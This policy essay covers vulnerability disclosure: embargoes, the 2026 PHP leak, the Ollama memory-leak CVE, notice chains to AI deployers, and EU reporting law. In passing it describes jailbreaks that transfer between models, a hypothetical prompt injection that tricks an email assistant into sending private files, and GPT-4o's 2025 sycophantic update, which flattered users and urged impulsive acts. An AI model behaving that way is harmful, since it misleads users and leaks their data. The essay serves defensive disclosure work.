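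### Supplier, selected operators, public

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling the supplier privately first and the public later, usually once a fix exists. It typically runs as follows:

1. The finder sends the supplier a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The supplier confirms the flaw, starts work on a fix and agrees a publication date with the finder.
3. The supplier may give selected organisations the fix early if they promise to keep it secret until that date. This period of secrecy is called an embargo.
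4. On the agreed date, the supplier publishes the fix and a security advisory.

Early notice is mainly for organisations between the supplier and the users. Linux distributors, for example, package free programs for their own users and may have to adapt a fix to older versions. If they learned of the fix only on publication day, their users would have to wait while attackers studied it.

People who share the details often label them with the Traffic Light Protocol, which Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains. Red information is for named recipients only, amber for an organisation and those of its clients who need to know, green for a trusted community, and clear for anyone. The labels have no legal force, and even the publication date can depend on an informal understanding. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that GitHub's private reporting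 tool has no field for an embargo or a disclosure date.

A supplier that hears first may do nothing. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) usually requires the supplier's consent before OpenAI publishes a flaw in that supplier's software. Because a slow supplier could then block publication, OpenAI reserves the right to tell others without consent in some circumstances. The Zero Day Initiative instead gives suppliers a 120-day deadline.

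### How many organisations should hear early?

Each extra organisation warned early can protect its own users sooner but adds to the chance of a leak. Suppose a program runs on a million servers. Organisations warned early can update their servers on publication day, and the rest take five days longer. Each organisation warned early has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, and a leak leaves all the servers exposed for three days before the fix is ready. The ten largest organisations run 400,000 of the servers, the next 40 run 200,000, and the next 150 run 100,000.

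The table counts exposure in millions of server-days, where one server-day is one server exposed for one day.

| Organisations told early (invented numbers) | Exposure avoided | Chance of a leak | Expected exposure from a leak | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 10% | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 39% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 87% | 2.6 | 0.9 |

If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the warning, telling 50 organisations is slightly better than telling 10, and telling 200 is much worse than either. If that chance rises to 2%, telling 10 is the best of the three.

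The totals don't show that early notice helps some server owners at the expense of others. With 50 organisations in the group, the owners of the other 400,000 servers get no benefit and face an average of 1.2 extra days of exposure because the notice might leak. Early recipients can also use their head start as advertising. According to Hackaday, a handful of companies had early notice of Heartbleed in 2014 and announced that they were already safe, while Linux distributors had no time to prepare.

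In October 2026 OpenAI proposed three tests for choosing early recipients: how far an organisation protects others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information (Help Net Security, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, 2026). Comparable organisations would face the same tests, and the software's maintainers would decide. Each recipient would get only the details its job requires. These tests should pick out the organisations with the most to contribute, but a small hosting company could fail them, and its customers would then wait with everybody else.

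A long embargo also gives people more time to leak. In 2018, news of Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors, broke six days before the end of a six-month embargo.

### The PHP leak

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used an OpenAI model to find a way to exploit a flaw in it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). The PHP Foundation had known of the underlying problem since 2024, but nobody had shown that it was dangerous. The foundation later called the delay "a structural failure", according to Cyprus Mail's *Websites down worldwide as critical cyber-security update issued* (2026).

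The fixes for this flaw and a related one took two months because they required major changes to PHP's core. Linux distributors and some other suppliers received them in advance. The maintainers planned to publish at 14:00 UTC on 22 October, but the embargo broke two days earlier. The table combines the PHP Foundation's account, reported in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), with a finding by Amazon, reported in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026).

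| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Somebody tries to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers spread online, along with some false details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces that it will release the fixes the next day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of a working attack |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, releases its own fixed version |
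| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes and a full advisory |

One of the first people to post the news was a self-employed consultant with no connection to the organisations involved. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant had heard from a contact that there was no embargo, and the contact had heard the same from someone else. An embargo can't restrain people who don't know about it, and each recipient may tell colleagues and friends, so the number of organisations on the list understates the number of possible leaks.

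The PHP Foundation complained that Chainguard's early release let attackers examine the fixed version for more than six hours before most users had a fix. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that he had consulted several researchers and had released the fix to everyone, not just his customers. The flaws were already public and copies of the video were circulating when Chainguard released the fix, so nobody can say how much the early release added to the danger.

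The security company Fastly made a similar complaint about another firm, which had begun filtering out attacks across its network before the release. Fastly argues in *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* that outsiders can work out a flaw by seeing what a filter blocks. The risk is real, though Fastly also protects websites and so had an interest in criticising a rival.

Several large organisations limited access to their services while they waited. On 20 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took many supporting services offline. The foundation's *Impact of PHP vulnerabilities on Wikimedia Cloud Services* (2026) explains that volunteers maintain the software for many of these services, so its staff could not guarantee that every copy had the fix. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services also went offline, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers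 some important lessons for IT leaders*. Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the website that carried its own guidance, so people could not look up its advice there.

About three weeks after the release, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the threat had been overblown. Reports of more break-ins followed. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reported in November that suspected China-linked hackers had used the flaws to enter a network affiliated with the US government.

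By then, more than half of the exposed servers still lacked the fix, according to figures from the scanning company Censys. That share is uncertain because outside scans of PHP servers erred in both directions. Even so, defenders lost about a day of preparation to the leak, while many servers stayed unpatched for a month after a fix was available. Slow updating probably caused far more exposure than the broken embargo.

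Amazon's finding also complicates the case for secrecy. Nobody knows how the attacker learned of the flaws by 17 October. They may have leaked earlier, or the attacker may have found them independently, which is plausible because another security company, Wiz, had found at least one on its own. As AI makes flaws easier to find, suppliers have less reason to assume that a long embargo keeps attackers from learning about them.

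### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not publicly name the algorithms or reveal their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

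Governments come third in the order that OpenAI proposed after the PHP leak. The maintainers and their technical partners hear first, followed by selected organisations that need a head start. More operators hear after governments, and the public hears last. But that plan is for software with maintainers who can repair it. The weaknesses in cryptography are in the mathematics itself, which many suppliers use and none can fix. A government can at least press many organisations to replace the affected systems.

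The public advice didn't name an algorithm, but it was still useful because organisations can protect themselves by moving to the newer standards. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned their own moves for several years from now, but brought them forward to the first half of 2027. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already urged owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up theirs, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*. But an organisation with hundreds of systems can't tell from the announcement which ones to replace first.

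Telling one government first could put everybody else at risk. The NSA, for example, protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, and it could use a secret weakness to spy. Telling many governments at once would be fairer to other countries but would make a leak more likely.

It is also unclear when this secrecy should end. A software embargo ends when the fix comes out, but replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. The companies themselves cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, secrecy gives defenders some extra time, but nobody knows how much.

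### What changes when the flaw is in an AI model?

A programmer can often fix an ordinary software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but an AI model learns its behaviour from data, so there may be no single line to fix. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of image-recognition systems that misread subtly altered pictures. In a competition to make such a system more robust, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time.

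Lohn and Hoffman conclude that notices should go to users as well as suppliers, and should focus on precautions instead of waiting for a fix. They observe that some flaws stay secret because nobody can repair them, which leaves users unaware of the risk. They also want more disclosures to include a working test attack, because customers often adapt a model to their own needs and may not be able to tell from a list of affected versions whether their copy is vulnerable.

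Sharing a test attack also helps attackers. Lohn and Hoffman thought this was less of a danger for AI than for ordinary software because attacks on AI were unreliable outside the laboratory. Their argument is less convincing now than it was in 2022, because many attacks on chatbots consist of text that anyone can copy. Customers may also have few precautions available, since a company that uses a hosted model can restrict what the model does but cannot retrain it.

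It is also hard to decide what counts as a flaw. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits. They point out that people expect models to make some mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email has little use, but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. Some failures are serious enough that a single case should count.

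For the rest, the question is statistical. Suppose a supplier says that its model gives a dangerous answer to fewer than 1 in 1,000 medical questions, and an outsider finds three in 2,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, three or more would turn up about 32% of the time, so the result is weak evidence against the supplier. Finding six or more would be much stronger evidence, because that would happen less than 2% of the time. Neither calculation works if the outsider picked questions that were likely to get dangerous answers.

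Suppliers and finders will disagree about such cases, so Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to settle disputes. Suppliers would publish more detail about what each model is for, and the definition of a flaw would expand to cover common uses suppliers had not foreseen. Automated checks would help reproduce reported problems.

The panel would need access to the model, and perhaps to private data about how people use it, and suppliers may refuse this access. The panel could also be slow. Cattell and colleagues themselves note that users of a hosted model often can't see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem after the supplier has changed the model. If the panel meets a month later, it may be unable to test the problem unless the supplier keeps old versions.

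The same flaw can affect models from several developers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, which often work on competitors' models too. The paper calls for a standard form for reporting flaws, and for developers to accept reports about a wide range of problems and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. It also calls for shared arrangements for passing each report to everyone it may affect, so that researchers do not have to contact every developer separately.

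Shared reporting would help the developers who would otherwise hear last, but as with early notice for software, each developer added to the list could leak the information. A central collection of unfixed flaws would also be an attractive target for thieves. Protection from legal action needs clear limits, or people who cause harm could claim they were doing research.

None of these proposals settles when to tell the public about a flaw that has no complete fix. Waiting for a complete fix could delay the notice forever. A better rule might be to publish once deployers have a workable precaution, or on a fixed date if none has been found by then.

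### Warning people without describing the attack

PHP's advance notice in October gave the time of the release and the severity of the flaws, but not what they were or which versions they affected. Administrators could still prepare. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) advised them to list every place they ran PHP, ask their hosting company when it would install the update, and schedule time to update their own servers. But without more detail, every administrator had to assume their servers were vulnerable.

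PHP's November notice, issued before another set of fixes, was more informative. It said that the new critical flaws affected all supported versions, but attackers could exploit them only on systems with unusual settings. This gave most administrators a reason to be less alarmed without telling attackers how the flaws worked.

A notice can also recommend a precaution before a fix exists. Two days after the October release, PHP disclosed a less urgent flaw that it planned to fix in its next regular update. It told users to leave one feature switched off until then (PHP, *News Archive*, 2026).

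The same approach could work for AI models. Suppose a supplier learns that outsiders can trick its email assistant into sending private files to strangers. It could tell deployers which product is affected, what could happen, and that a person should approve every message to a new address until further notice. Deployers would not need the text that triggers the fault. Attackers would still learn from the notice that a weakness exists and roughly where, so the supplier would have to judge whether enough deployers would take the precaution to justify that risk.

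Some deployers will need to know whether their adapted version is vulnerable. The supplier could send test cases privately to those it trusts, or run the test itself and report only whether the system passed. In the German trial on website privacy, researchers offered owners a similar tool for checking their settings. A tool for AI flaws would have to confirm that the person asking controls the system, because attackers could otherwise use it to find vulnerable systems.

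## Which AI deployers can be reached, and what do they need to be told?

AI developers can reach most customers who use a model on the developer's servers, because those customers have accounts with an email address. Deployers who buy the same model through another company are harder to reach, and the developer usually has no way to contact people who downloaded it. Hosting companies could notify many of the people who run downloaded models, and the software used to run the models could also deliver notices.

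What deployers need to know depends on the problem. They have to install an update within days if the software that runs a model has a security flaw, but need months for testing when a model is withdrawn. Developers currently give much better notice of withdrawals than of changes in how a model behaves.

### Three ways to run a model

Suppose a clinic wants an assistant that answers patients' questions. It can pay a developer such as OpenAI to run the model, and send the questions to that model over the internet. It can get a model indirectly, through a cloud company such as Microsoft or inside a booking program whose maker has built one in. Or it can download a free model and run it on its own machine with serving software, which loads the model and answers requests.

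| Arrangement | Who has the clinic's contact details | Who can apply a fix | What the clinic still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from the developer | The developer | The developer, for all customers at once | Test its assistant after changes and move to a new version before the old one closes |
| Through a cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company, sometimes after the developer supplies a new version | The same, using the cloud company's dates and settings |
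| Inside another product | The product's maker | The product's maker or its suppliers | Find out which model the product uses and install the product's updates |
| Self-hosted | Often nobody | The clinic | Hear about the flaw, install the fix and check for a break-in |

Self-hosting also multiplies the number of issuers. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) examined 48 software projects used to build and run AI systems and found that together they depended on 11,508 packages. If each package had one security notice every ten years, there would be about three notices a day. A clinic would use only part of this software, but it would still need a machine-readable feed to keep up.

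### How notices get lost between companies

A notice about the model inside the clinic's booking program may have to pass from the developer to a cloud company, then to the program's maker, and then to the clinic. If each of the three companies passes a notice on 80% of the time, the clinic gets it 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If each also takes four working days to do so, the notice arrives more than two weeks after the developer wrote it.

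These figures are invented, and the losses would be uneven, because when a cloud company fails to pass on a notice, all its customers miss it. Clinics could also subscribe to the developer's own notices. If 20% did, the share reached would rise from 51% to 61%, but a clinic can subscribe only if it knows whose model it is using.

A developer's notice can also be wrong for customers who use the model through another company's service. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI developers and seven companies that host models for others. Anthropic closed its Claude 3 Haiku model to direct customers on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Microsoft's Azure cloud adds a default content filter that OpenAI's direct service lacks, so a description of what an OpenAI model will refuse may not hold for Azure's customers. Hosts can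 also use less precise numbers to make a model cheaper to run, which can change its answers even if the developer has changed nothing. Only one of the seven hosts disclosed the number format it used for each model.

Downstream operators sometimes detect a problem before any notice reaches them. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes an attack on Ultralytics, a widely used AI package, in which attackers published versions that secretly used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Developers whose programs included the package detected the activity themselves, and used public discussion threads to work out what had happened and share remedies. Formal vulnerability databases can be far slower, with delays of up to 392 days.

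### What each kind of notice has to contain

| Problem | What the deployer needs to know | Time to act |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability in serving software | Affected and fixed versions, a precaution for anyone who can't update, and how to check for a break-in | Hours to days |
| Flaw in a model's behaviour | Affected products and dates, what can go wrong, and a precaution | Hours to weeks |
| Change or rollback | The date, the old and new versions, and what behaves differently | Ideally before the change |
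| Withdrawal | The closing date, the suggested replacement and known differences | Months |

In the discussions that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, problems with models and data often had no concrete solution, and the remedies people found were often indirect. A notice about a flaw in a model's behaviour may therefore give the clinic only a precaution, such as having a nurse approve any answer about doses.

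The developer of a hosted model can often correct its behaviour for everyone without deployers' help. Deployers may still need to know when the problem began, so that they can review what the model told people before the fix. For example, a clinic that learns only that the model has improved has no reason to check last week's answers.

### Withdrawals: months of notice, and some mistakes

OpenAI's *Deprecations* describes how the company withdraws models. OpenAI emails customers who are actively using the model, lists the shutdown date and a replacement on a public web page, and adds a blog post for larger changes. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants. Preview models can close with much less notice, such as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons, but it promises to give as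 much notice as it reasonably can.

On 11 June 2026, OpenAI told users of the August 2025 version of GPT-5 that it would shut the model down six months later, on 11 December.

The emails are sometimes wrong or unclear. One that customers reposted on OpenAI's developer forum, under the heading *Deprecation notice*, includes a correction that one model was not being withdrawn. In November 2026, forum users asked about an error in another email and whether OpenAI and Azure had different closing dates for the same model. Azure sends its own notices. In 2025 Microsoft promised customers with active deployments at least 60 days' notice before retiring a generally available model, and it also gave each model an earliest retirement date at launch. A company that uses both services may therefore get two notices with different deadlines and must follow the one for the service that runs its assistant.

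ChatGPT users had less warning when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in 2025. The company removed several older models from ChatGPT at once, which disrupted people's work, according to VentureBeat. After complaints, it restored some of the models and promised clearer communication.

### Changes that customers discover for themselves

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

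The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The Decoder (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that free users had the old version back and paying users would follow later that day.

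OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later said that its release notes had contained too little information. Some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the formal tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. As with Boeing's letters about the MD-11, the issuer's judgement of the danger determined how much it disclosed. Even a conscientious release note would probably have described a minor improvement.

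The rollback could not undo advice that people had already taken. A short message inside ChatGPT would have reached those who had used the model during those days, including those who don't follow Altman on X. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle changes to the models in ChatGPT and to explain their known limitations.

Businesses that build on a model face a similar problem when they request it by a general name, or alias, such as "gpt-5". The developer can point the alias at a newer version, and the customer's program then uses that version without anyone installing it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept one alias for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Anthropic says that its aliases "update over time", and Google says that its automatically updated alias always points to the latest stable version.

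Abraham and Bucknall scored what the nine developers disclosed publicly:

| Practice | Developers out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 |
| Lists which version each alias currently refers to | 2 |
| Flags changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| Publishes a changelog that software can read | 2 |

Most changelogs covered new models and prices, and fewer than half of the developers recorded changes in how existing versions behaved. None of the seven developers that also ran a chatbot disclosed exactly which version the chatbot was using, and only Mistral listed chatbot updates in its changelog for developers. One person scored the developers, although a colleague checked the evidence. The scores cover only public material, so a developer that emailed its customers about a change would get no credit for it.

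Deployers can protect themselves from unexpected model changes by requesting a fixed version instead of an alias, which is called pinning. From the Claude 4.6 generation onwards, for example, Anthropic documents model names that always refer to one version. Pinning works only until the developer withdraws that version, which happens on a set date. The developer can also still change the filters and standing instructions around a pinned model.

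Deployers can also run regular tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research showing that a new version can do better overall but worse on particular tasks, so the clinic can learn little about its own assistant from a developer's announcement of higher scores. If a change made the assistant mishandle 2% of the clinic's questions, a daily test of 20 typical questions would catch at least one bad answer about 33% of the time, and a test of 100 about 87% of the time. The clinic would then know that something had changed, but not what or why.

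It would be impractical for developers to email customers about every adjustment. Abraham and Bucknall propose sorting changes by their effect. A large shift in what a model can do or what it refuses would require a new safety evaluation, a measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter would require a log entry. The thresholds are only illustrative so far, and a developer could tune its model to pass the chosen tests while the model's behaviour changed in other ways. But a machine-readable log would suit small changes well, because a deployer whose test fails could see at once what the developer had changed the day before.

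### The Ollama fix that looked like any other release

Ollama is a popular free program for running downloaded models. In February 2026 the security company Cyera reported a flaw that let anyone who could reach an Ollama server over the network read parts of its memory, including users' messages and the passwords and keys for other services. The flaw was rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity.

Version 0.17.1 of Ollama contained the fix, but its release notes did not mention it. A copy of the notes in a software repository, *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, lists six changes in 0.17.1, such as support for another family of models and lower memory use, but none about security. Mondoo, a security company, dates the release to 24 February. The other dates below come mainly from the timeline in Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026).

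| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Cyera reports the flaw to Ollama |
| 24 February | Ollama releases version 0.17.1 |
| 25 February | Ollama acknowledges the report, shows Cyera a fix and asks it to arrange a catalogue number |
| 26 February | Cyera warns that users won't know the update is urgent unless Ollama labels it as a security fix |
| 2 March | Cyera requests a number from MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities |
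| 28 April | Echo, another organisation that can issue numbers, assigns CVE-2026-7482 |
| 4 May | The catalogue entry appears |

MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) was published almost ten weeks after the release. During that time, a deployer could have read every release note and seen no reason to hurry, and tools that compare installed software with published advisories had no entry to find. The delay continued downstream. The software company Red Hat opened a tracking entry for one of its community packages on 12 May and left the package's maintainers to work out whether the flaw affected it (Keshri, 2026).

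Most of the ten weeks were spent waiting for a catalogue number, a delay Ollama did not control. But Ollama could have added a sentence to the release notes without waiting for the number. Its reasons for leaving the fix unlabelled are not public, but doing so would not have hidden the flaw from attackers, who could study the change in Ollama's public code.

The missing label also matters to people who search for security news automatically. When Nguyen and colleagues searched discussions from AI projects for words such as "vulnerability", about 1% matched. A trained classifier marked 14% as related to security. The classifier makes mistakes, but the gap suggests that a deployer who filters for obvious words will miss many of the discussions related to security.

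Ollama's desktop app can download updates automatically, which should make labels less important, but version 0.17.1 would not update itself, so its users had to download a later version by hand. In May 2026 the technical website Borecraft reported unfixed security flaws in the Windows updater and advised users to turn it off, which would put them at risk of missing the next unlabelled fix. A later release included a change to "harden update flows", with no further explanation.

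In its advisory of 5 May, Cyera told deployers to install the fix within 24 hours or block outside access to the server, to find any other copies exposed to the internet, and to replace passwords and keys that an attacker might have read. The release notes had included none of these instructions. As at Equifax, the passwords and keys would have needed replacing even after the fix was installed.

### Thousands of exposed servers, changing every day

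Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed to the internet. Daily scans reported in *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer at any one time. The scans ran from February 2025 to February 2026 and looked for addresses where Ollama answered on its usual port. They found 152,137 different addresses over the year, but most had gone by the last day, when the scans found 16,059. The true number of servers is higher, because the scans would have missed those on other ports.

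Ollama doesn't require a password by default. A direct installation accepts connections only from the same computer, but following the usual instructions for running Ollama in Docker, a system for packaging software, opens it to other machines. Many Ollama servers may therefore be public by accident.

Very few of the addresses running vulnerable versions upgraded. Xu and colleagues tracked five known flaws from the release of each fix, or from the start of their version data if the fix was older, to February 2026. By then, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses with a vulnerable version had moved to a fixed one, between 30% and 65% had disappeared, and the rest still ran a vulnerable version. Hundreds of other addresses had appeared for the first time with software already out of date.

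The overall figures looked much better. For one flaw, the share of servers with a vulnerable version fell from 61% to 41% in two months, mostly because old servers left and newer ones arrived. A supplier that watched only the total could easily conclude that its notices were working. However, the study tracked addresses instead of machines, so if an owner replaced an old server with an updated one at a new address, it would count as a departure and an arrival. Some of the turnover may therefore have been real upgrades.

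*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of software. Of 63,243 AI services open to the internet, 45.6%, or nearly 29,000, had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify accounted for more than 90% of the vulnerable services. Good notices from these three projects could therefore have covered most of the vulnerable services, if the projects had known where to send them.

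### Why one round of emails would reach few of them

In earlier trials, emails went to the owners of websites that mostly stayed at the same address. The addresses of exposed Ollama servers turn over much faster. About a quarter (26.4%) appeared on only one day, and the median was five days. A campaign that reached every exposed server on the busiest day of the year, 25 April 2025, would have covered 16,821 addresses, or 11% of those seen over the year. About 390 new addresses appeared each day, so within five weeks they would have outnumbered the servers exposed on an average day.

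The 11% figure somewhat understates the value of a single campaign, because an address seen for one day counts the same as one seen for a year. About 10% of the addresses appeared on at least 90 days, and those give attackers the most time. Notifying their owners would be more useful, but they are hard to find. More than half of all the addresses had no registered name that might identify who was using them.

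Hosting companies are better placed to warn server owners. A hosting company can scan its own network every day, match an address to a paying customer, and warn the owner of a new server within a day or so, which no outside researcher could do reliably. The ten companies with the most exposed servers accounted for 46.69% of the exposure, counting each address once for every day it was open. The top five (Alibaba Cloud, Akamai, Hetzner, Contabo and Tencent Cloud) accounted for about a third.

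If the ten companies' messages reached 80% of the customers concerned and 50% of those promptly closed off their servers, exposure would fall by about 19% (0.4669 × 0.8 × 0.5). The 80% and 50% rates are invented, so this is only a rough estimate. The gain is modest, but unlike the gain from a single campaign, it would continue as long as the companies kept scanning.

The main obstacle is that hosting companies may be unwilling to help. Hosting staff interviewed by Stivala and colleagues generally regarded flaws in a customer's website as the customer's job, and they may take the same view of AI servers. A company could save time on each case by sending the message automatically. It could also block the port on new servers until the customer opens it. That would stop accidental exposure without anyone having to read a notice, but it would inconvenience customers who meant the server to be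 public and had protected it another way.

### Reaching people who downloaded the software

Suppliers of free software could ask people to register before downloading it, or build the warning into the program. Each method misses some people and reveals some information about those it reaches.

| Method | Whom it misses | What the issuer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before download | People who got a copy elsewhere or changed their email address | Who downloaded the software |
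| Program fetches a list of notices and checks its own version | Machines that are offline or have the check switched off | Which internet addresses fetched the list |
| Program reports its version to the supplier | The same | Which version runs at which address |
| Hosting company scans its network | Machines in homes and offices | Which customers run exposed servers |

Registration seems the weakest of these for software that people copy freely. Cyera cites more than 100 million downloads of Ollama from Docker's online library, many times the number of exposed servers. Automated systems can download the same program repeatedly, and one download can end up on many machines. The person who registered may also have left the company by the time a flaw appears. The supplier would also hold a list of who uses which software, which would help an attacker choose targets if it leaked. An optional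 mailing list for security notices would collect fewer names, but they would belong to people who want the messages.

If a version check is built into the program, every copy of the software includes it. The check reveals least to the supplier if the program downloads the full list of notices and looks up its own version, because it then doesn't have to send the version number. The supplier still sees the internet address and time of each download, which may be enough to show that a particular company uses the program. If an independent company distributed the list, it would have those records instead of the supplier.

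If machines reported their version to the supplier, the supplier could count how many still lacked a fix and judge whether its notice had worked. But this would also create a central record of vulnerable machines. A supplier could get most of the benefit from a small random sample of machines whose owners had agreed, without storing the machines' addresses.

Ollama already has part of what it needs to deliver security notices. Since version 0.22.1, it has been able to update its list of recommended models without an update to the program itself, and the same connection could carry the notices. A pop-up would work on a desktop computer, but a server may run for months without anybody looking at its screen. On a server, Ollama would have to write the warning to its logs, send it to an address chosen during installation, or refuse outside connections until someone dealt with the warning. Refusing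 connections would get attention fastest, but it could also take the clinic's assistant offline in the middle of the day, so it would suit only the most serious flaws.

A downloaded model is harder to cover because it is a file of numbers and cannot check for notices. The software that runs it could compare a fingerprint of the file with a published list of models with known problems, but this works only for exact copies, because training the model further changes the fingerprint. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research that found links between models were often implicit and poorly tracked, on a scale of more than two million models on the sharing site Hugging Face alone. Anyone who publishes an adapted model could help by naming the exact version it came from, so that a notice about the original could also reach people who run the adapted model.

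## What must software and AI suppliers by law tell their customers?

The law requires suppliers to report more to governments than to customers. Since September 2026, the EU has required makers of software and connected devices to inform affected users when attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. Companies that run AI models on their own servers mostly fall outside that law. AI laws in the EU, California and New York mainly require developers to publish documents or report serious incidents to an authority, which may not pass the reports on to the model's users.

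What customers hear depends largely on the verb in each legal duty. A duty to inform normally means push delivery, and a duty to make something available means pull delivery. If the duty is only to report to an authority, customers may not be told anything.

| Duty | Kind | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14(1) to (4): exploited flaws and severe incidents | Report | Authorities | 11 September 2026 |
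| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14(8): the same events | Inform | Affected users | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I: advisory messages with security updates | Inform | Users | 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 20: corrective action on high-risk systems | Inform | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26: risks and serious incidents that deployers notice | Inform and report | Supplier and authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 |
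| AI Act, Article 53: documentation of general-purpose models | Make available | Companies that build on the model | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 55: serious incidents with the most capable models | Report | Authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 73: serious incidents with high-risk systems | Report | Authorities | In practice, with the high-risk rules |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and report | Public and state | 1 January 2026 |
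| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and report | Public and state | 1 January 2027 |

The later AI Act dates follow a postponement that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026.

### When attackers are already exploiting a flaw

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware that connect to a device or network, from operating systems to toys. According to its text on EUR-Lex, a manufacturer must report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product, meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. The manufacturer must also report severe incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into its update channel.

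Manufacturers send the reports to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the vulnerability or incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

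The reporting period starts once an initial assessment makes the manufacturer reasonably certain that somebody is exploiting the flaw. Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* gives the example of a customer who reports stolen data at 4.30 on a Friday afternoon, and says that a notification on Monday may already be late. But it also explains that manufacturers need not staff a weekend service, and that a support ticket nobody sees until Monday doesn't start the period, which slightly favours companies that don't check their messages at weekends.

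A flaw that only well-meaning researchers have found does not trigger these duties, however serious it is. For example, a manufacturer whose product contained the PHP flaw would not have faced a deadline when Calif discovered how to exploit it, but would have once there was evidence of a real attack.

### Who counts as an affected user?

Article 14(8) requires the manufacturer to inform "the impacted users" and, where appropriate, all users. The regulation doesn't define "impacted users". It most naturally means everyone who runs an affected version, since they are all exposed, but a manufacturer could argue that it means only those whom attackers have reached. The notice must include any precautions that users need to take, in a machine-readable format where appropriate.

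The law sets no deadline in hours for this notice. If a manufacturer does not inform users in a timely manner, the CSIRT may, but need not, inform them itself if it considers this proportionate and necessary.

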